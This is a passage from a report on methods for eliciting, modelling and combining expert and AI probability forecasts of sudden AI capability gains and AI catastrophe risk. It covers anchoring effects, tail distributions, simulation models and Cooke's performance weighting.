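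The lower answers are not necessarily more accurate just because people had more help with them. The examples could have pulled the answers down, just as the familiar range from 1 to 99% could have pulled the first answers up. The size of the shift measures how loosely people held their numbers, not the probability of extinction. By September 2024, the institute had not repeated the experiment with superforecasters or experts, who may be harder to sway because they are used to small probabilities or have settled views.

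The one-in-30-million figure matters even to a planner who works with 1% and 5%, because most of these people had begun with a number such as 2%, which turned out to mean little more than "unlikely". An expert who gives a 1% chance of a jump in AI capability could also mean little more than that. Karger's example of a mismatch between words and numbers is Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. As he recalls it, she told a *New York Times* podcast that she was optimistic about the risk of AI causing human extinction, and then put the chance at about 15%.

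In a comment on the post by the Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, Stan Pinsent suggests first asking whether the chance lies between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and so on, and then narrowing it down. This doesn't rely on anyone's knowledge of lightning, but the choice of where the bins start and stop could still influence the answer. The institute planned to test whether good forecasters can compare very small probabilities without contradicting themselves, and to check their accuracy in simulated worlds where the true probabilities are known.

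### Stages and stories

A forecaster can also break a rare event into less rare stages. Suppose a leap requires three things to happen in turn, and someone's considered probability for each, given the ones before it, is 21.5%. The leap then has a 1% chance. Under the noise model, with a 5% chance of misreading each memory, asking about the leap directly would produce an average answer of 5.9%. Asking about each stage would produce average answers of about 24.4%, which multiply to 1.5%. This reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because the stage probabilities are closer to the middle of the scale, where noise distorts answers less.

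Breaking a jump into stages works only if the forecaster judges each stage on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. Suppose they judge three stages separately and give each one 20%, for a combined probability of 0.8%. If success at the first stage would raise the chances of the second and third to 60% each, the correct answer is 7.2%, nine times as high. Stages in AI progress are likely to be linked, since a model that speeds up research also makes the next advance more likely. A chain of stages also describes only one route to a jump, and there could be others.

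Showing people the probability of each path to an outcome can distort their judgment of the total. In earlier experiments, people who learned the small probability of every path judged the outcome less likely, which psychologists call the Unlikelihood Effect. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, reanalysed those experiments and found that a small group of people with extremely low answers accounted for much of the effect. They suspected that these people had misunderstood the numbers. It is safest for the facilitator to do the adding and multiplying, and for the expert to see the total only as a check.

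The last technique is to imagine that the extreme has already happened and explain how. In SHELF, a short version of this is to consider a report of a value just outside the limits. A longer version would ask an AI researcher to write a paragraph, dated two years from now, explaining why capability had advanced twice as fast as anyone expected. This can bring up causes that the researcher would not have found by thinking of more cases like past ones.

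It also makes those causes feel more likely. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* describes two experiments in which mock jurors read about a murder suspect whose DNA matched a sample from the crime. Jurors gave more weight to the suspect's claim of a coincidence when they could easily imagine other people who would match too. A vivid story about a sudden AI capability gain could raise a forecaster's stated probability in the same way, even if the story contained no evidence.

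Stories are therefore more useful for setting limits than for judging the probability of a named event. People usually set their limits too close together, so a story that pushes them apart usually helps. People also tend to overestimate the probability of an unlikely event once someone has named it, and a story is likely to make that worse. A facilitator who uses stories should use them while the expert is setting limits, then wait a while before asking for any probability.

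### A worked interview

Many of these techniques fit into one interview. In the example below, an expert forecasts how much the best ECI score will rise during 2027. The index works well here because the gain is a single number with a known source. The expert and the answers are invented.

The facilitator first defines what is being forecast, because a vague definition can change the result as much as a jump in capability would. In the FrontierMath market, an AI's score counted only if running the AI cost no more than paying people to do equally well. Before the end of 2024, a trader asked how OpenAI's 25% score would count under that rule. He guessed 5–10%, while the organisers of the forecasting survey behind the question first estimated 16%, then 24% after rethinking the costs. For the ECI, the facilitator defines the gain as the highest score of any publicly released model at the end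 of 2027, minus the highest at the end of 2026. Both scores come from the edition of the index that Epoch AI publishes in January 2028, so that revisions to old scores don't look like progress.

The expert then reads a short file of evidence, which SHELF uses to stop people relying on whatever they heard most recently. The file shows the slowest and fastest periods as well as the trend, so that the expert doesn't start from a single number. Gains ranged from 3.8 to 17.5 points over the five twelve-month periods ending each June and December from June 2024 to June 2026.

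| Step | What the facilitator asks | The expert's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | "Name a gain so small, and one so large, that a result outside them would really surprise you." | 4 and 26 points |
| Challenge | "In January 2028, Epoch AI reports a gain of 27 points. Do you suspect a mistake, or can you explain it?" | Can explain it, if AI has begun to run whole research projects. Raises the upper limit to 36 |
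| Median | "At what value would you be equally happy to bet £10 on a higher gain or a lower one?" | 15 points |
| Quartiles | "If the gain is above 15, what value splits that half into two equally likely parts? And below 15?" | 19 and 12 points |
| Fast tail as a value | "What value does the gain have a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding? And a 1 in 100 chance?" | 25 and 28 points |
| Fast tail as a probability | "How likely is a gain of more than 28 points, twice the recent yearly pace?" | 4% |
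| Fast tail as a date | "By what date is there a 5% chance that the best score will be 25 points above its level at the end of 2026?" | June 2028 |

The facilitator first checks that the values are in order. They rise from 4 to 12, 15, 19, 25, 28 and 36, so the expert seems to have understood the questions.

The expert has given two contradictory answers, a 1 in 100 chance that the gain exceeds 28 points and a 4% chance of the same thing. The facilitator points this out without saying which answer should change, and offers a choice between betting on a gain above 28 and betting on drawing a red ball from a bag of 100. The expert prefers the bag when it has four red balls, prefers the gain when it has two, and has no preference when it has three. The expert therefore gives a gain above 28 a 3% chance, which makes 28 the 97th percentile. After some thought, the expert moves the 99th percentile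 up to 33.

The date is inconsistent as well. A 5% chance of gaining at least 25 points by the end of 2027 is equivalent to a 5th percentile of December 2027 for the arrival of that score. By answering June 2028, the expert implied that the chance by December 2027 was lower than 5%. They had calculated that the usual pace of 14 points a year would produce 25 points by October 2028, then chosen a date a few months earlier. The expert had not noticed this anchoring on the trend while thinking about levels. They change the date to the end of December 2027.

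For the final check, the facilitator asks about stages. The expert gives a 20% chance that AI will be running whole research projects at a leading developer by mid-2027. If so, they see a 12% chance of a gain above 28 points, and otherwise a 1% chance. The total is

0.20 × 12% + 0.80 × 1% = 3.2%

This is close to the 3% from the bag of balls. The agreement is reassuring, but the expert had the 3% in mind and may have chosen numbers to fit it, so a careful facilitator would ask the stage questions on another day. The facilitator also restates the result as 1 in 32, the chance of a fair coin landing heads five times in a row, and asks whether a gain of that size would surprise the expert as much.

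The written record includes the expert's first answers as well as the revised ones. Here the 99th percentile rose from 28 to 33 points during a single conversation, without any new evidence about AI. That 5-point rise equals about four months of progress at the recent pace, and a planner who read only the final figure would not know how unsure of it the expert had been.

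## Can a model supply the tail that people cannot judge?

The expert in the invented interview raised the 99th percentile by 5 points in one conversation but did not change the median or quartiles. People find the middle of a distribution easier to judge than its tails, so an analyst can ask only about the middle and use a model to estimate the rest.

### A curve through the quartiles

The simplest model is a standard curve. Suppose a forecaster's median for the longest AI time horizon two years from now is 4,100 hours, with quartiles one doubling either side, at 2,050 and 8,200 hours. The normal curve, the t curve with five degrees of freedom and the Cauchy curve can all fit these three values exactly. All three curves are symmetrical with a single peak, but their tails thin out at different speeds.

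| Curve | 90th percentile, in doublings above the median | 95th | 99th | 99th percentile in hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 45,000 |
| t, five degrees of freedom | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 100,000 |
| Cauchy | 3.1 | 6.3 | 32 | 16 trillion |

The Cauchy figure is absurd as a forecast, but the other two are both plausible, and the forecaster's three answers give no reason to prefer 45,000 hours to 100,000. A t curve can arise when someone believes in a normal curve but is unsure how wide it should be, which is most people's position on AI progress.

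Asking for a 90th percentile as well may not settle which curve to choose, as Gosling (2018) showed in *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions*. Experts can often judge probabilities only to the nearest five percentage points, so a stated 90th percentile could be anything from the 87.5th to the 92.5th. Gosling allowed for that imprecision in all five of an imaginary expert's answers, plus a small error in the values themselves, and could still fit practically any symmetrical, single-peaked curve, including the Cauchy. He also expected the imprecision to be greater further into the tails.

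Gosling recommends showing experts what the fitted curve implies and letting them revise their answers. This helps somewhat, since people are better at judging a range than producing one. But experts who are asked whether 45,000 or 100,000 hours looks right still have to judge the 99th percentile.

Lopsided answers cause another problem. A normal curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it can't match three values that are unevenly spaced. Quantile-parameterised distributions are curves whose parameters are the stated quantiles themselves, and Perepolkin, Lindström and Sahlin (2025), in *Quantile-Parameterized Distributions for Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, reviewed the main families. One of the earliest, the Myerson distribution, takes a lower quartile a, a median m and an upper quartile b. The value at any probability u is

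Q(u) = m + (b − m) × (rᵏ − 1) / (r − 1)

Here r is (b − m)/(m − a), which measures how lopsided the answers are. The exponent k is a standard curve's value at u divided by its value at the upper quartile. Because k equals −1, 0 and 1 at the three stated quantiles, the result always passes through them. Beyond the quartiles, the result depends heavily on which standard curve is used.

The expert in the interview gave quartiles of 12 and 19 points for the 2027 gain on the ECI, with a median of 15. Three standard curves covered in the review give these tails:

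| Standard curve | 95th percentile of the gain | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 27 points | 35 points |
| Logistic | 29 points | 43 points |
| Hyperbolic secant | 31 points | 50 points |

The 95th percentiles are within 4 points of each other, but the 99th percentiles differ by 15 points, about a year of progress at the recent pace. All three versions also give no chance to a gain below 3 points, because a lopsided Myerson curve ends on its shorter side. An analyst who didn't check might rule out near-stagnation without noticing.

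Perepolkin and colleagues suggest asking the expert for one more extreme quantile after fitting the curve, and switching to a heavier-tailed curve if the answer lies beyond the fitted value. The interviewed expert's final 99th percentile was 33 points, slightly inside even the lightest of the three tails, so the check would give no reason to switch. If the expert is overprecise, however, this result is little evidence that the lightest tail is heavy enough.

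The metalog is a more flexible family that can take more than a dozen quantiles, although some sets of answers don't produce a valid curve. In *Evidence-Based Expert Judgment in Flood Risk*, Rongen (2024) tested whether a smooth metalog through experts' percentiles represented their views better than the traditional stepped distribution. Neither represented them adequately, and he recommended asking experts for more percentiles.

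### Extrapolating from past extremes

An analyst with enough data can estimate the shape of the tail instead of choosing it. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with events rarer than any on record. Its central result for this purpose is that, above a high enough threshold u, the tails of very different distributions come to resemble a single family, the generalised Pareto distribution. Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, use it in this form:

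P(X > y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξ(y − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets how far observations typically go past the threshold, and the shape ξ sets how quickly the tail thins out. When ξ is negative, the quantity has an upper limit. When ξ is zero, the tail declines exponentially. When ξ is positive, the tail is heavy, so very large values remain possible. In the following example, one gain in ten exceeds the threshold and σ is 2 ECI points.

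| Shape ξ | 99th percentile, in points above the threshold | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| 0 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 8.6 | 36 |

If the formula holds above one threshold, it also holds above every higher one, and only σ changes. The analyst can therefore estimate the shape parameter ξ from moderately large events and apply it to enormous ones. This works only if future events come from the same process as past ones and no new mechanism takes over at larger sizes.

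Without such a formula, setting a bound far into the tail takes many past observations. Pasche and colleagues start from a method that sets bounds using the errors of past forecasts. It guarantees 99% coverage under mild conditions, but the bound is infinite if there are fewer than 99 past errors. By the same arithmetic, the 17 record gains on the ECI since GPT-4 can support a finite bound with at most about 94% coverage.

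The Pareto formula can produce a finite bound from fewer observations, but it may then underestimate the extreme quantile. Pasche and colleagues protect against this by using the upper end of a confidence interval. One way to get a 99% bound is to estimate the 99.5th percentile and take the upper end of a 99.5% confidence interval around it. With only a few large gains, that upper end could be too high to help a planner.

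### Experts and flow records on the Meuse

Hydrologists face a milder version of the same shortage. In July 2021, heavy rain caused the largest flood ever measured on the river Meuse at Borgharen, in the Netherlands. To set design conditions for the river, Dutch authorities use a model that recombines past rainfall into long artificial records. In 50,000 simulated years, it had produced no summer flow as large.

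Rongen, Morales-Nápoles and Kok (2024), in *Using the classical model for structured expert judgment to estimate extremes*, tried to improve on this by combining measurements with expert judgment. They had 30 to 70 yearly peaks for each tributary, too few to determine the shape of the tail. They modelled each tributary with the generalised extreme value distribution, a relative of the Pareto form designed for yearly maximums.

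Seven experts met in July 2022 and practised on another river, the Weser. They received maps, rainfall statistics and soil data for the Meuse, but no measured flows. Ten seed questions were about the flow that each of ten tributaries exceeds once in 10 years on average, which the researchers could estimate reliably from the records. Another ten were about the flow exceeded once in 1,000 years, and six were about how the tributaries' peaks add up downstream. The experts answered each question with a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile.

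Two of the seven experts passed the calibration test, with scores of 0.68 and 0.19. The other five scored below 0.01. Most of the group tended to guess too low. The best-calibrated expert also gave the least precise ranges. Under Cooke's method, the two who passed received more than 98% of the weight in the group's combined answers.

The researchers then fitted the model to the measurements alone, to the experts' answers alone, and to both. The measurements reduced uncertainty only about fairly frequent floods, and the experts' answers only about extreme ones. Rongen and colleagues judged the combination the most plausible. No one has a thousand years of flow data to check it against, so the researchers weighted the experts by how well they estimated 10-year floods and assumed that this skill carried over to much rarer ones.

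A similar study of AI would have much less evidence to use. The ECI provides six half-year gains since mid-2023, and reasoning models arrived during that period, so even those six may not come from one process. A tributary's valley and soil change slowly by comparison. Rongen and colleagues could also use evidence from other rivers and climates. They limited the shape parameter with a standard assumption that leans towards heavy tails, and a very large collection of rainfall records from around the world supports a similar assumption. Nobody has a comparable collection of records for technologies like AI.

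An analyst could still ask AI experts what size of gain has a 1 in 10 chance of being exceeded in a half-year, score their answers against the results, and give more weight to the best scorers' forecasts of rarer gains. These seed questions would take years to build up and would cover only gains like those already seen. The 2021 flood shows that a method with a good record can still fail if it can only rearrange past events.

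### Simulating the causes

A simulation can produce combinations of inputs that have never happened. The analyst gives each input a range, draws one value from each range, calculates the outcome, and repeats this thousands of times. The 99th percentile of the outcomes serves as the estimate of the fast tail, so no expert has to state one.

A model's tail still depends heavily on choices about the inputs, particularly whether they move together. Suppose the speed-up in AI research is the product of three multipliers, such as those from better coding, better research ideas and cheaper experiments. Each has a median of 2 and a 95th percentile of 4, and follows a bell curve when measured in doublings. The median outcome is an eightfold speed-up in every row of this table.

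| How the three inputs vary | 99th percentile of the speed-up | Chance of more than 64-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 44-fold | 0.2% |
| With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair | 88-fold | 2.2% |
| In perfect step | 150-fold | 5% |

The median looks the same whether the program draws the inputs independently or with a moderate correlation, but independent draws make the extreme outcome ten times less likely. The inputs probably are correlated, since an AI that is unexpectedly good at coding may well be unexpectedly good at other research work. Overprecision in the inputs also makes the model understate the tail. Doubling the width of each input's range raises the 99th percentile from 44-fold to about 240-fold, even with independent inputs.

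Correlations may be easier to elicit than extremes. Rongen reports that every expert in the Meuse project passed a test on how strongly the tributaries' floods depend on one another, although most had failed the test on the size of the floods. He cautions that more complex patterns of dependence might be harder. Even so, asking AI experts how the inputs move together seems better than setting the correlations to zero by default.

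Breaking a question into parts doesn't always help. Rongen asked experts when individual stretches of dike along the Dutch Rhine would fail, and at what flow at least one dike on the river would fail. The answers to the broad question were more credible. When he scaled up the detailed answers to the whole river, small differences in the tails of the inputs had large effects, and the failure probabilities were not believable.

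The form of a model's equations can affect its forecast more than any input. The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, built a timelines model that extends METR's time horizon until AI can take over coding at a leading developer. The 2025 version gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On such a curve, infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first, so if the first takes 3.6 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after three years.

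A blogger who writes as titotal objected that this curve largely determined the forecast, whatever time horizon the simulation started from. The accelerating curve does produce early dates even from pessimistic starting points. With a first doubling of 3.6 months, ten doublings take about 23 months. An AI that started with a time horizon 16 times shorter would need fourteen doublings, but would reach the same level only about 4 months later. If every doubling took 3.6 months, the delay would be about 14 months.

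Eli Lifland, one of the model's designers, accepted some of the criticisms but defended the acceleration. He argued that an AI that could do any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite time horizon, so growth in the time horizon must speed up at some point if such an AI is ever to exist. This is a reasonable argument for acceleration, but it gives little basis for estimating when it happens or how sharp it is, and the fast tail depends on both. In a later version of the model, the parameter for this acceleration can move the arrival of an "Automated Coder" anywhere from 2028 to 2050.

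Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden's 2025 model for the research group Forethought starts from a later milestone, AI that can do all AI research and not only the coding. It simulates a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves its own algorithms without more hardware. The main inputs are the initial speed-up, how far software is from its physical limits, and the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software improves twofold for each doubling of total research effort. Each twofold improvement comes faster than the last if r is above 1, and slower if r is below 1.

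Davidson and Houlden gave r a range of 0.4 to 3.6, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. That choice alone puts r above 1 in 58% of the simulated futures and above 3.6 in none. They estimated about a 60% chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. They acknowledged that guesswork strongly influenced these results. The 99th percentile would come from runs in which several inputs are near the top of their ranges, where the choice of limits and correlations matters most.

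Critics of the idea argue that AI researchers would still need computing power for experiments, and that a shortage would soon hold them back. Davidson has replied that researchers can run smaller experiments and use better algorithms to get more out of the same hardware. The disagreement is about which process would operate, so more simulated runs can't settle it.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend that independent institutions test influential models of this kind by attacking their main assumptions, varying the inputs and comparing predictions with outcomes. They also advise planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios instead of optimising around a single estimate. Simulations suit this use well because a run in which progress speeds up 64-fold shows what would have to be true for that to happen, which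 can be useful even if the probability the model gives it is off by a factor of ten.

### Asking an AI for the probability

Large language models (LLMs) can now supply probabilities, and they can answer repeated questions about rare events without fatigue. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of LLM forecasts. It uses the four eligible models that score highest on the ECI, with at most one from each model family. The first four were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. Every week, each model does its own web research and submits its probabilities with a short rationale (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). The headline figure is the unweighted median of the four models' probabilities.

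The Forecasting Research Institute's launch post, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), gives the first results for an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity.

| Period | AIRO's probability | Human experts' probability on a similar question |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | – |
| By the end of 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

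The four models disagreed by a factor of five about 2050, from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

AIRO also links risk to capability. Each model forecasts the highest ECI score six months ahead, then gives its risk forecasts again assuming scores above or below its median. In September the median forecast for 10 March 2027 was 176, about 3 points above an extension of Epoch AI's trend line. When each model assumed a score at its own 75th percentile, its probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, taking the ensemble figure from 0.47% to roughly 0.67%. The 75th percentile is only moderately high, so this factor can't be applied to the 95th or 99th percentile, where a jump might change the risk much more.

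The main evidence for trusting these numbers comes from ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting ability. Its questions, as Epoch AI explains, come from prediction markets and from databases of figures such as share prices and economic statistics. In July 2026, the institute reported that an AI had matched superforecasters on the test. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from people working largely alone, while superforecasters normally work in teams and update often. The company sells human forecasts, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but its description of the baseline still matters. It also points out that an earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown, so it is unclear how much of the skill is the AI's own.

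*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a more recent contest with new human forecasts. Ten professional forecasters from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference easily explained by chance, though four of the professionals beat every individual bot. This suggests that on ordinary questions the best AI forecasters are about as good as very good human forecasters.

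A model with that level of skill can still make large errors at 0.01%. These contests mostly reward accuracy on events with a real chance of going either way, and a model that forecast 0.01% when the true probability was 0.1% would hardly lose any points. Forecasts of 0.01% should come true about once in 10,000 questions, and no one has resolved nearly that many questions about catastrophes.

Corrections that help in the middle of the probability scale can also have huge effects at the bottom. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such comparisons, describes a test on 177 Metaculus questions in which recalibration lowered an AI's average squared error from 0.0999 to 0.0934. The human crowd's error was 0.0952. The recalibration method, Platt scaling, stretches or shifts the log-odds of every forecast. A 1.3-fold stretch would turn a forecast of 0.01% into about 0.0006%.

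The conditional forecasts have weaker support. After talking to people at the institute, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters had done significantly worse on conditional questions about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on such questions. He adds that both human and AI forecasters have kept underestimating AI progress, which would affect the ECI forecasts that AIRO's conditions depend on.

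A conditional forecast isn't a causal one, either. Risk might be higher in futures with a high ECI score partly because developers also compete more fiercely in those futures. Slowing capability alone would then reduce the risk by less than the factor of 1.42 suggests. The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, to test whether AI forecasters can tell conditional forecasts from causal ones. Researchers can change one thing in a saved game, replay it many times from the same position, and count how often a rare outcome occurs.

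## How should several people's tails be combined?

The headline figure on the AIRO dashboard is the median of four AI models' forecasts. A planner who consults several human experts also needs a rule for combining their answers into one forecast. The usual rules often give similar results for the middle of the forecast but can give very different tails.

Suppose two experts forecast how many times the longest AI time horizon will double over a given period. Expert A expects 2 doublings and expert B expects 5. Each forecast is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one doubling, so A's 99th percentile is 4.3 doublings and B's is 7.3.

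Averaging quantiles means taking the mean of the experts' values at each percentile. The mean of 4.3 and 7.3 puts the combined 99th percentile at 5.8 doublings. Averaging probabilities means taking the mean of the chances that the experts give to each outcome:

P(more than x) = ½ × P(more than x, according to A) + ½ × P(more than x, according to B)

A sees almost no chance of more than 7.1 doublings and B sees a 2% chance, so the average is 1% and the combined 99th percentile is 7.1 doublings. Averaging probabilities this way gives about a 10% chance of exceeding 5.8 doublings, compared with about 1% under the other rule. If the time horizon starts at 40 hours, the 99th percentile is about 5,300 hours when probabilities are averaged and about 2,300 hours under the other rule.

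A third option is to take the median of the experts' values at each percentile. With two experts, this is the same as averaging quantiles. The two methods differ once we add expert C, who expects 2.5 doublings with the same spread.

| Rule | 99th percentile with A and B | 99th percentile with A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging quantiles | 5.8 doublings | 5.5 doublings |
| Averaging probabilities | 7.1 | 6.9 |
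| Taking the median | 5.8 | 4.8 |

The median is now C's forecast, so the group supposedly gives a 1% chance of exceeding a level that B gives a 57% chance of exceeding. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) describes the median as the most extreme form of trimming, which discards the outermost values. Trimming protects the group from one careless answer, but it also ignores a well-informed minority. AIRO's headline figure is also a median, so it would not move if the most pessimistic model doubled its probability of catastrophe.

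Another weakness of averaging quantiles is that the answer depends on the unit. Averaging A's and B's 99th percentiles in doublings gives about 2,300 hours, but averaging them in hours gives about 3,600. The unit doesn't affect an average of probabilities.

### Noise or rival views of the world

Howerton and colleagues suggest averaging quantiles when the disagreement is noise, and averaging probabilities when the experts hold rival views of the world. If A and B both expect the current trend to continue but misread the chart in opposite directions, their errors should cancel, and the truth probably lies near 3.5 doublings. If A expects the trend to continue and B expects AI to take over most AI research, one of them may be right, but neither expects 3.5 doublings.

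In a starker example from Cooke and colleagues, one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging their quantiles produces a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. The width of the combined range doesn't depend on how far apart the experts are. If B expected 50 doublings instead of 5, averaging quantiles would still give a standard deviation of one.

Experts seem to disagree about sudden jumps in AI mostly because they disagree about which process is at work, which favours averaging their probabilities. This uses the same formula as the weighted sum a single forecaster should take over possible processes, with experts in place of processes. Averaging quantiles makes more sense for filling a gap between two forecasts of different things, such as estimating an expert's forecast for 2028 by averaging the quantiles of their forecasts for 2027 and 2029.

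If every expert is already calibrated, averaging their probabilities makes the combined forecast too wide, unless they all give the same forecast. But experts usually give ranges that are too narrow, so the extra width can bring the combined forecast closer to calibration. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) compared averaging quantiles with averaging probabilities on the seed questions from 49 panels. By the usual 5% standard, averaged quantiles failed the calibration test in 28 panels, and averaged probabilities in only two.

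Averaging quantiles did better, however, in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (2013), where Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler used forecasts of US growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Those forecasters work from much the same data on a familiar process, so more of their disagreement may be noise. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, cites similar results for forecasts with large biases. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) proposes a compromise between the two averages. In the AI example, a compromise would put the 99th percentile between 5.8 and 7.1 doublings, but the analyst would still have to decide where.

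No averaging rule can add an outcome that every expert has overlooked. If A and B both expected 2 doublings with the same spread, all three rules would put the 99th percentile at 4.3. Their agreement would be little reason to trust that figure, because Cooke (2025) found in *Wisdom or Madness* that agreement among experts does not predict how well a panel performs.

### Cooke's performance weights

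A simple average gives every expert equal weight. Cooke's classical model also averages probabilities, but gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions. Each weight combines the expert's calibration score with an information score, which rewards concentrated forecasts.

To calculate the information score for a question, the analyst takes the range from the panel's lowest 5th percentile to its highest 95th percentile, including the true answer if known, and extends it by 10% of its length at each end. If p is the probability of each of the expert's four intervals, as in the calibration formula, and r is the share of the range that the interval takes up, the score is

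Σ p × ln(p / r)

The score is zero for an expert who spreads probability evenly over the range. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, give examples on a scale from 0 to 100. An expert who places the three percentiles at 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one who places them at 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.14.

An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their average information score. Calibration affects the weights more because it varies far more between experts. Suppose three experts have calibration scores of 0.83, 0.10 and 0.01, and information scores of 1, 1.5 and 2. Their weights are 83%, 15% and 2%, so the third expert has almost no influence despite having the most concentrated forecasts. The analyst can also give zero weight to anyone whose calibration score is below a cutoff, usually chosen so that the combined forecast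 does best on the seed questions.

Cooke and colleagues set performance weights using about 80% of each panel's seed questions and scored the combined forecast on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of 49 panels, and the score, calibration multiplied by information, was typically 1.63 times as high. The whole gain came from narrower forecasts, because the average calibration score was slightly worse with performance weights (0.43 compared with 0.54). A planner who cares mainly about the fast tail may reasonably prefer the wider, equal-weight forecast.

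The method also leaves much of the tail to the analyst. Experts don't usually give percentiles beyond the 95th, so the analyst spreads the last 5% of each expert's probability evenly up to the top of the extended range. In the example with A and B, the top is 7.3 doublings, and the combined forecast assigns zero probability to anything higher. With equal weights and the same answers from both experts, extending the range by 50% instead of 10% would raise the 99th percentile from 7.1 to 9.0 doublings.

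### Objections to weighting experts

Ten seed questions are a small sample for judging an expert. Hanea and Nane describe two imaginary experts who give the same 5th and 95th percentiles on all ten questions and differ only in four medians. The first has a calibration score of 0.83 and the second 0.39, although the second expert's four medians are exactly right. Weights can therefore be unstable. For a 2018 panel of 20 experts on melting ice sheets, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights 560 times, leaving out a different three of the 16 seed questions each time. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and seven of those eight received all the weight in some recalculations and none in others.

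Defenders reply that the differences between experts are larger than chance would produce, as the shuffled panels showed. Cooke and colleagues accept that their tests support the method in general but not the weights in any one panel. Hanea and Nane now recommend at least 15 seed questions for most studies. That helps with the 5th and 95th percentiles, but on average only 0.3 of 15 answers would fall outside a calibrated expert's 1st-to-99th percentile range.

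Another objection is that one or two experts often receive nearly all the weight. Cooke and colleagues found that the gain over equal weights was 2.0 times in panels where the best expert received everything, compared with 1.4 in other panels. Hanea and Nane add that "weight zero does not mean value zero", because others have often contributed the same knowledge and because every expert's answers help to set the range. Even if A had all the weight, B's answers would widen the range enough to raise A's 99th percentile from 3.9 doublings to 6.5.

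But that stretching comes from how the analyst draws the curve, not from B's reasons for expecting fast progress. With the original normal curves, the 99th percentile is 7.1 doublings when B has half the weight, 6.3 when B has a tenth, and 4.3 when B has none. Excluding an expert changes the fast tail far more than giving that expert a low weight, so a planner should check what the forecast would be without the cutoff.

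The hardest objection for AI is that unprecedented events have no good seed questions. Hanea and Nane suggest borrowing from neighbouring subjects. When researchers needed forecasts of how a parasite would affect an oyster species it had never infected, they tested the experts on other parasite–oyster pairings. AI forecasters could similarly answer questions about unpublished results from past training runs or about sudden advances in other technologies. This is only partly convincing, since Hanea and Nane themselves call past results from a neighbouring subject a "last resort" and say that researchers have yet to learn how well experts' knowledge carries over. Where no convincing seed questions exist, weighting everyone equally at least avoids favouring people for an unrelated skill.

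### Widening everyone's ranges

Recalibration corrects for overprecision shared across a group, meaning that its members' ranges are too narrow, instead of choosing among the members. Suppose the group's 5th-to-95th percentile ranges have missed the true value 30% of the time instead of 10%. If the errors follow a bell curve, the ranges should have been about 1.6 times as wide, so the analyst widens everyone's future ranges by that factor.

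A factor that corrects the 5th and 95th percentiles may still be too small for the 1st and 99th. O'Hagan's taxi exercise suggested that many people give almost the same values for the second pair as for the first. If someone's 95th and 99th percentiles are identical, they remain identical after widening, so outcomes exceed the corrected "99th percentile" 5% of the time.

Large surprises may also be more common than a bell curve implies. Suppose the experts space their percentiles like a bell curve, but the errors follow a t curve with three degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails. The factor that corrects the 95th percentile is then about 1.9, but when the same factor is applied to the 99th percentile, outcomes still exceed it 2.2% of the time. Learning a separate factor for the 99th percentile would take many more past forecasts. Even then, a factor learned while AI progress followed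 a steady trend would be of little use for estimating the size of a break from that trend.

Recalibration can also correct the same error twice, because averaging probabilities already widens the combined forecast. If the analyst widens A's and B's curves by 1.6 and then averages probabilities, the 99th percentile rises from 7.1 to 8.3 doublings. Widening the curves and then averaging quantiles gives 7.2, close to the 7.1 from averaging probabilities alone. It is therefore safer to base the correction on the combined forecast's past misses. The beta-transformed pool, which *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) lists among the alternatives to simple averages, can apply this correction by passing the averaged probabilities through an adjustable curve.

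### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

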